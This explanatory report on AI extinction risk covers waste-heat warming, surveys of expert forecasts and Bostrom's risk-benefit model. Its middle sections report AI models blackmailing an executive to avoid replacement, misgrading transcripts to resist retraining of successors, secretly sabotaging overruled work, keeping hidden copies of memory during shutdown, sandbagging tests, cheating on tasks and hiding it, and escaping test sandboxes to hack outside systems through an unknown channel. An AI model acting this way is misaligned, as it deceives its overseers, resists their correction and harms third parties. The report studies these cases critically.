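Greenblatt and others worry that AIs might run so much industry that the Earth becomes too hot to live on. This could happen without any of RAND's three routes or any intention to kill, and the physics is simple enough to work out.

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. At present this hardly matters, because humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. To get rid of extra heat, the Earth has to become warmer, and the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry releases *H* trillion watts and the average surface temperature is now 288 kelvin (15 °C), the new average is about

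*T* = 288 × (1 + *H*/120,000)^(1/4).

Heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise the average temperature to 295 kelvin, about 7 degrees of warming. Heat equal to all of that sunlight would raise it to about 342 kelvin, or roughly 70 °C. If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches *H* after ln(*H*/20) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Warming | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 10% growth | Years with yearly doubling |
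|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.4% | 46 | 6.4 |
| 7 °C | 10% | 67 | 9.2 |
| 12 °C | 18% | 73 | 10.1 |
| 42 °C | 72% | 88 | 12.1 |
| 54 °C | 100% | 91 | 12.6 |

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use the same equation to study how long a technological species could keep growing on one planet. They cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 degrees might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about 12 degrees of warming, heat stress could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including people. At about 42 degrees, so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its oceans.

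The equation probably underestimates the warming. When Balbi and Lingam tested it against a climate simulation of the heat from industrial regions, the equation gave 0.36 degrees and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. The equation also leaves out further changes to the atmosphere that the warming would cause. However, it gives the temperatures at which the climate would eventually settle, and the oceans would delay the warming. With yearly doubling, the total heat released by the thirteenth year would be enough to warm the whole ocean by only about one degree, although the land and the surface water would heat up much sooner.

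Even 12 degrees of warming wouldn't kill everyone, because the polar regions would still be cool enough. At 42 degrees or more, people would need artificially cooled shelters, and they would get them only if the AIs were willing to spare them. But growth at these rates wouldn't stop at 12 degrees, and with yearly doubling, warming would reach 42 degrees two years later.

### Whether growth could be that fast

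Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, waste heat would warm the Earth by 7 °C in about 320 years and raise its average temperature to 70 °C in about 440 years. The danger within a lifetime depends entirely on the assumption that AI would speed up this growth.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Including the natural greenhouse effect, which their equations leave out, shortens this to about 62 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, points out that people couldn't live on the Earth long before then. At 15% growth, the 12-degree threshold is about 46 years away.

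They chose 15% because AI's demand for electricity has recently grown that fast. But their calculation applies that rate to all the energy humanity uses, and by their own figures AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's energy use grew at that rate, it would take about 40 years to reach humanity's present energy use, and the boiling point would be more than a century away.

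Growth might be much faster if robots could build more robots. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates in *The industrial explosion* that once AI could do all physical work, the number of robots might double in about a year. One reason is that American factories already produce about half the value of their buildings and equipment each year, so they could double in two years if everything they made went into more factories. Better management by AI might shorten that. Forethought calls the estimate tentative and elsewhere gives "a few years". With a doubling time of three years, 7 degrees of warming would be 28 years away.

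Doubling the number of robots would also come nowhere near doubling total energy use. Companies have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, and these use a negligible amount of power. The number of robots would have to grow for a long time before their heat mattered, unless AIs also took over existing factories and power stations.

An industry running at 12,000 trillion watts would use up the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium in less than two years, based on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for those fuels. To keep heating the planet, it would need energy collected in space and sent down to Earth, or nuclear fusion, which doesn't yet supply commercial power. Seawater contains enough fuel to make fusion practically unlimited.

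Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming for the same power, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on them. Balbi and Lingam show that perfect panels would add heat equal to only about 30% of the power they supplied, which is the sunlight the ground would otherwise have reflected. Real panels waste most of the light they absorb, so they would add more heat for the same power. Perfect panels over the Earth's entire surface would warm it by about 27 degrees, but covering that much of it would already have destroyed every field and forest.

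Forethought thinks the world's energy use could grow between a thousand and ten thousand times. A thousandfold increase from fusion would warm the Earth by about 11 °C, and a ten-thousandfold increase would take it well past 70 °C. AIs could therefore make the planet uninhabitable without meaning to. These estimates don't establish how likely that is, because the result depends on a growth rate that everyone has to guess and on nobody deciding to stop.

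People would see dangerous warming from waste heat coming. At 10% annual growth, they would have about 27 years between the first degree of warming and the twelfth, which is plenty of time to close power stations or move industry into space. With yearly doubling, they would have less than four years. If they had already given up control to AIs, they could only hope that the AIs would slow down for their own reasons, perhaps because computers are harder to cool on a hotter planet.

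## Experiments and incidents: how present AI systems behave

Researchers can partly test whether training gives AIs goals that conflict with ours. They can now put a model in a fictional workplace, give it a reason to disobey, and count how often it does. There were also real incidents in 2026, serious enough that OpenAI twice interrupted the training of its most advanced models.

### Blackmail in an invented company

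In the best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal at a fictional company and access to its email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it with a newer version and was having an affair. Leading models used the affair to blackmail him in 65% to 96% of runs, according to VentureBeat.

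Lawfare describes another scenario, in which nobody threatened the AI. Its goal was something like promoting American industrial competitiveness, its company changed direction, and an apparent competitor wrote to ask for confidential plans. The conflict of goals was enough to make some models leak them, as the theory predicts. But the researchers had supplied the AI's goal, so the result is little evidence that training by itself produces unwanted goals.

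The main objection is that the tests left the models few other choices. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic itself stressed it had designed them that way, and that the models would normally refuse harmful requests. An AI in a real office could complain to somebody else, and it wouldn't usually find blackmail material in the inbox at the moment it had a reason to use it. So the 96% figure doesn't predict how AIs would behave at work. However, the models often disobeyed direct instructions not to do such things, which is harder to attribute to the scenario.

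Anthropic has since greatly reduced blackmail in these scenarios. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Some of that model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

### Grades that would lead to retraining

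AI companies increasingly use one model to grade another, and the grades can determine what the next model learns. Lynch and colleagues tested whether a model would still grade honestly if the consequences conflicted with its preferences.

Researchers took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help either with an experiment meant to distress other AIs or with running a system for watching citizens. They asked a second model, the judge, whether the first had followed its operator's instructions. The correct grade was "non-compliant" every time, but the researchers also told the judge that the company would use transcripts with that grade as negative examples, to discourage similar refusals in future models.

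Anthropic's models often gave the wrong grade. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 86% of 90 attempts. In one attempt, it reasoned that the literal answer was "non-compliant" but that giving that grade would teach future models not to refuse, and it answered "compliant".

A vague question could explain some of these errors, because a judge might treat a principled refusal as obedience to a higher rule. So the researchers reversed the consequence by telling the judge that "compliant" transcripts would become the negative examples. They also tried a stricter definition of compliance and, separately, let the judge decline to grade. The table shows the share of attempts in which two of the models gave the wrong grade.

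| What the judge was told | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The honest grade discourages refusals | 86% | 74% |
| The wrong grade discourages refusals | 17% | 3% |
| As in the first row, with a stricter definition | 7% | 7% |
| As in the first row, with an option to decline | 4% | 17% |

Mythos Preview was still wrong 28% of the time when no consequence was stated, so vagueness explains part of the result. But vagueness can't explain why reversing the consequence made such a difference, since the transcripts, the question and the correct answer stayed the same. Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview usually refused to give either grade, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow. The wrong grades in the last row are more troubling because those judges could have declined but chose to mislead instead.

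Lynch and colleagues acknowledge a clear bias in the experiment, which is that they picked refusals that Claude models tend to judge correct. Four models from other companies gave the wrong grade in only 1% to 14% of attempts, but they might do worse on subjects where they have stronger preferences.

Some of these judges broke the rules to stop future AIs from helping with mass surveillance, a motive many people would sympathise with. Their behaviour is good evidence that people can't always rely on AIs to help correct other AIs, and a model could protect bad values in the same way. But it is hardly evidence that AIs would let humanity die, because the judges acted more like an AI with decent values that won't accept correction than like one that doesn't care whether people live.

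### Sabotage, obedience and shutdown

Lynch and colleagues also simulated AI agents doing longer jobs. In one simulation, the agent worked on a research project that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. The project's leader had heard the agent's objections and overruled them. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done and let the team believe the work had gone as planned. Eleven other models hid their interference in only one of 220 runs, though all eleven sometimes stopped or changed the work without permission and told the team about it.

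Gemini's output mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so it may partly have been playing a role. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether it was playing a role.

In a simulated fraud, AI agents were often too obedient. A company founder asked the agent to help hide a payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered or created misleading records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In some runs, GPT-5.5 disobeyed the founder and used his laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop acting. The most obedient models were very easy to control, but that is good only if the right people control them.

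Another simulation came closer to the resistance to shutdown that the theory predicts. Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully, but when the operator began one, it copied its memory files. When he told it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another. Lynch and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and they had searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour. They warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not to rank models.

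### Reasoning about tests and training

The safety lab Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes cases in which the model deliberately did badly on a test to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the goals in its instructions significantly affected its behavior.

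In October 2026, Apollo reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

These observations are weaker evidence of resistance to correction than the grading experiment, in which researchers changed the consequence and the answers changed too. A model can consider an idea without acting on it, and its written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behaviour. Still, the observations suggest that a model can start thinking about how to influence its own training without anyone building a scenario to provoke it.

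Reasoning of this kind also makes tests harder to interpret. OpenAI found that after heavy training for capability, one experimental model reasoned about its situation so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test. Awareness of a test can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better, because the model might, as OpenAI points out, recognise a safety test and wrongly conclude that the testers want it to follow a dangerous instruction.

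### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Cheating is easier to measure than hidden goals. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

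GPT-6.2 Astra, from OpenAI, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. Models from the same company can have very different rates, as the two Gemini models show.

Deleting the wrong file is far less serious than harming humanity, and an agent can cut corners without having a lasting goal of its own. The usual reply is the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An Anthropic study in August 2026 gives this reply some experimental support. It found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, as InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

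Rates also depend on the kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested on cyberattack tasks sometimes tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, and adds that models often failed to admit cheating afterwards.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether telling models not to cheat reduces cheating. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. This is one of the few experiments that vary how much direction people give. More direction produced much less cheating overall, which is some reason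 to expect more cheating if people gave no direction.

### The July attack and the two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. InternetUA reports that they were looking for answers to the test.

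Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that the agents hacked four other services, which OpenAI hadn't named. The agents had been working together for months beforehand through a channel that employees didn't know about.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed its first pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the July attack and evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking. Astra had played no part in the attack, but on August 7 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk in its safety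 policy.

Smaller training runs resumed while the largest planned one stayed on hold. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring, which had mostly focused on the work it thought riskiest. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If it flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

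The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run for search tasks reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI had meant to give the agent only a stored copy of the web. It admitted that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

This time, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI permanently stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its public products continued as usual. According to the same report, the run's rewards already penalised this sort of escape, but the penalty did not prevent it.

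Hours before announcing the second pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that some agents found access keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

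The second pause ended on October 1. By then OpenAI had published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further changes. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also began monitoring all internal uses that involve tools after learning that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

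Anthropic had this problem too. 北京商报 describes an Anthropic review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, which found three incidents where Claude models had got out of badly isolated test environments and reached real computers. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

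Nobody permanently lost control in any of these cases, and the agents are not known to have sought lasting power. OpenAI also responded far faster in September than in July, though the September incident was less serious.

### Whether low rates are reassuring

An optimist could reasonably take these experiments and incidents as evidence that control works. The best models now seldom cheat, Anthropic has cut the rate of blackmail in its old tests, and OpenAI noticed its September incident within minutes. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to oversee.

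How much comfort to take from a rate of 0.8% depends partly on how often people use the model. If each run were independent, the chance of at least one instance of cheating in 100 runs would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55,

or 55%. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 4.1%, it would be over 98%. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and most cheating would do little damage. But companies run agents an enormous number of times, so even rare behaviour will happen somewhere.

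Even if some present models rarely behave badly, that is a reason to keep control, because developers get low rates of bad behaviour largely by finding it, training against it and testing again. A world that gave up control might start with some well-behaved models, but nobody would be checking whether their successors were worse. It would also contain the models that ranked among the worst on Gray Swan's list, including open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model without its developer's supervision.

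The evidence is about AIs' goals and how reliable present control is. It doesn't test takeover or extinction, because no experiment gave a model a real chance to seize power or measured what it would then do with people. A model might blackmail a fictional executive and still have human survival among its goals. MIRI also warns that a model might avoid cheating only until it has enough power.

All these models had also been through training meant to make them useful and safe, and people were supervising them, so their behavior is indirect evidence about a world without control. AIs in that world could behave worse because nobody corrected them. But much of the disobedience in the experiments was a reaction to control, such as a plan to replace the model, a threat to retrain its successors or a manager who overruled it. Giving up control would remove many of those provocations but not the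 incentive to cheat, which in July was enough to lead agents to enter other companies' computers without anyone threatening them.

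## Surveys and forecasts of extinction from uncontrolled AI

No experiment can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, so some researchers have asked people with relevant knowledge for their best guess. The largest of these surveys come from AI Impacts, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. The researchers invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part.

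Nearly all respondents answered one of three randomly chosen questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed slightly in the cause they specified, and one had a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
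| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

### The narrower question with the higher answer

The last two numbers in the first and third rows can't both be right. Any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI would also be caused by AI advances, so the third question covers only some of the cases in the first. Its answer should be no higher than the first question's, but the median was twice as high.

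No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The gap between the two means is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%).

A better explanation is that people find a specific story easier to believe than a general category. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked a second group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and the same break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may likewise have made respondents think of a particular disaster. Some may also have misread the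 question as asking what would happen if people did lose control.

Either way, changing a few words doubled the median. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they had first seen the odds of some rare events, such as dying from lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys, Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, as far as she knows, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right that the typical respondent didn't mean one in a million. But the difference between 5% and 10% is too sensitive to wording to support any conclusion.

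The FAQ also addresses the concern that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median estimate of 5%, so it is hard to attribute the result to a few activists.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sample for estimating the risk of extinction. All three versions of the question combine extinction with disempowerment, and Grace says it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to each. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind.

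The same respondents doubted one part of the theoretical case, that AI systems would seek power. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median rating was below an even chance. These answers are three years old and predate nearly all the experiments with AI agents. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon".

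### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the institute, the tournament had four stages, in which participants made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. They had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade each other.

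The median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction but didn't count disempowerment, so its figures are much closer than AI Impacts' to being estimates of the chance that everyone dies.

Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, tried again with 22 people. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither changed its estimate much. They were closer on a broader question, whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. The concerned group put that chance at 40%, and the sceptics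 put it at 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%.

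The institute found no link between how well people did on the 38 questions with known answers and their views of long-term risk, so the results don't show that the experts are also right about extinction. They give the sceptics little support either, since the questions also covered subjects like nuclear weapons and green energy, and none could test how a powerful AI would treat people. But the missed forecasts are one more reason not to dismiss the risk on the grounds that capable AI is far away.

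Forecasters' views have changed only modestly since then. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this around 2050 if it happened. Experts also gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans, on a scale that measures only the size of the impact. The published summary has no forecast of extinction. More than half of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

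### The September 2026 warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His post had more than 110 million views within days.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and publicly agreed with Coxon, gave the widely repeated estimate of a more than 10% risk within ten years. Coxon gave no number. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also clarifies that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, not fake. His reason was that researchers who see the dangers carry on for fear that a competitor will get there first.

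Some people dismissed all this as marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). Hubinger still worked there, but he said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

The journalist Ian Krietzberg made the better criticism that Coxon revealed nothing that wasn't already public and that his case was "broad ideas-based" (Fortune, 2026). The warning is therefore good evidence of what some insiders believe but adds little evidence that they are right. Hubinger knows far more about training AIs than most forecasters, but people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in making it safe. His figure for a single decade is more than three times what the tournament's median AI expert gave for the rest of the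 century.

Other well-known estimates vary just as much. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes where nobody dies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an existential catastrophe with LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. Its survey found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, so some of the lower estimates may come from people who have never considered the argument for existential risk.

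### What the public thinks

Polls taken around this time found widespread worry, but the results depend heavily on the question. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, though Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Questions about concern tend to produce high numbers because people can be very concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely.

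In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, only 27% said that extinction from AI was likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, notes that just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps voters who expect extinction but care more about other issues think it is a long way off, think politicians can't prevent it, or don't fully believe it is likely.

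Liberals and conservatives have also begun to differ in how much they worry about AI ending humanity, though nothing about AI itself explains why. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed about the same, at 44%.

A smaller survey, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, asked directly about control. More than half of the respondents said the risk of a catastrophe from losing control was at or above the highest level they would accept. Respondents could differ on what that level was, so this is more a judgement about policy than a forecast.

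### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of this disagreement in Lex Fridman podcast interviews recorded between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and then find where an optimist and a pessimist contradicted each other. For existential risk, they compared more than 9,000 pairs of arguments.

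The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts, which made up about 39% of their premises but only 19% of their basic disagreements. Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40% of the disagreements, forecasts for 26%, and values for 11%. Both sides generally agreed that extinction would be terrible.

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He thinks countermeasures will appear as they did for earlier technologies, and that people's own AI assistants will block manipulation by hostile ones. Yampolskiy thinks that AIs will keep modifying themselves, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs, and that people would get no second attempt after an extinction.

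Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues didn't judge whose premises were true. But their results suggest which optimistic arguments would still apply without control over AI. Most of LeCun's argument wouldn't, because gradual improvement helps only if people use the time to fix problems. Optimists also commonly argue that AIs lack the drives that would lead them to harm us, because people design AIs, whereas evolution produced our drives. If they are right, this argument would apply even without human control.

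### Judgement without a track record

Weather forecasters improve by learning from their mistakes, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Survival would also give little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years, another gives 0.1%, and someone trusts them equally. If humanity survives the decade, that person should lower their trust in the first expert only from 50% to about 47%.

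Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts in her surveys are reliable, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys proved them wrong. Second, governments have to make decisions about AI that depend on somebody's guess about the future, acknowledged or not. Both reasons are sound, and they justify taking the risk seriously, but not any exact percentage. Experts can add more by explaining what their guesses depend on, as Carlsmith did with his six premises, because some of those premises can be tested long before the final outcome.

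Like Carlsmith's estimate, nearly all of the guesses are also forecasts for a world in which people presumably keep trying to control AI, not one in which they have no control. Even when AI Impacts asked about "human inability to control" AI, respondents estimated the chance that people lose control and that this leads to catastrophe. Dividing that estimate by the chance of losing control would give the chance of catastrophe once people had lost it.

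Two researchers could both answer 10% and still disagree about how likely a loss of control is to be catastrophic. One might put the chance of losing control at 20%, which implies that losing it would be catastrophic half the time. The other might put that chance at 80%, which implies a catastrophe only one time in eight.

This calculation would also not quite describe a world that had given up control voluntarily. People who try to control an AI are most likely to fail if it is very capable and strongly resists, so their failure would be a bad sign about its goals. A decision not to try would not be evidence about its goals either way, and the AI might turn out to be harmless.

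The nearest thing to a survey about a world without control over AI is a questionnaire given to attendees of a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the questionnaire added the word "unimpeded" to AI Impacts' first question. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The added word may have raised the average, but so may the two years of AI progress between the surveys and the fact that respondents had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign the two versions within one group of experts, and ask about extinction and disempowerment separately.

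## Models that weigh extinction risk against the benefits of AI

One argument for accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is that superintelligence might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill nearly everyone now alive, and people often risk death for much less. A few philosophers and economists have built mathematical models to work out how much risk would be worth taking. Some of their answers are very high, and at first sight they seem to support letting AI develop without control.

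### Surgery for a fatal condition

The highest answers come from Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people worry about extinction from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. A person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but without superintelligence about 170,000 people would still die every day, and nearly everyone now alive would die within a century.

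His imaginary patient has severe heart disease and expects to live several more months without surgery. The operation might kill the patient that day or add many healthy years. A sensible patient would compare these possibilities and might wait if a more skilful surgeon was likely to become available.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only effects on people alive today. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, and the loss of future generations does not make it worse. He also leaves out questions he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation.

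His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and at that rate the average person would live for roughly another 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

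(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching is better for people now alive if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make *m*₀ 1/40 and *m*₁ 1/1,400. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

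The highest acceptable risk of extinction is much lower if AI does less for medicine. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which AI adds only 20 years of life, so that people have 60 years left instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% figure therefore comes mostly from assuming that AI would nearly abolish ageing, although 33% is still a very large chance of killing everyone.

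The acceptable risk also depends on how long a person would otherwise live. Suppose again that AI adds 20 years to everyone's life. A person with eight years left could accept a risk of up to 71%, while a child with 70 years left should refuse anything above 22%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would probably favour one too.

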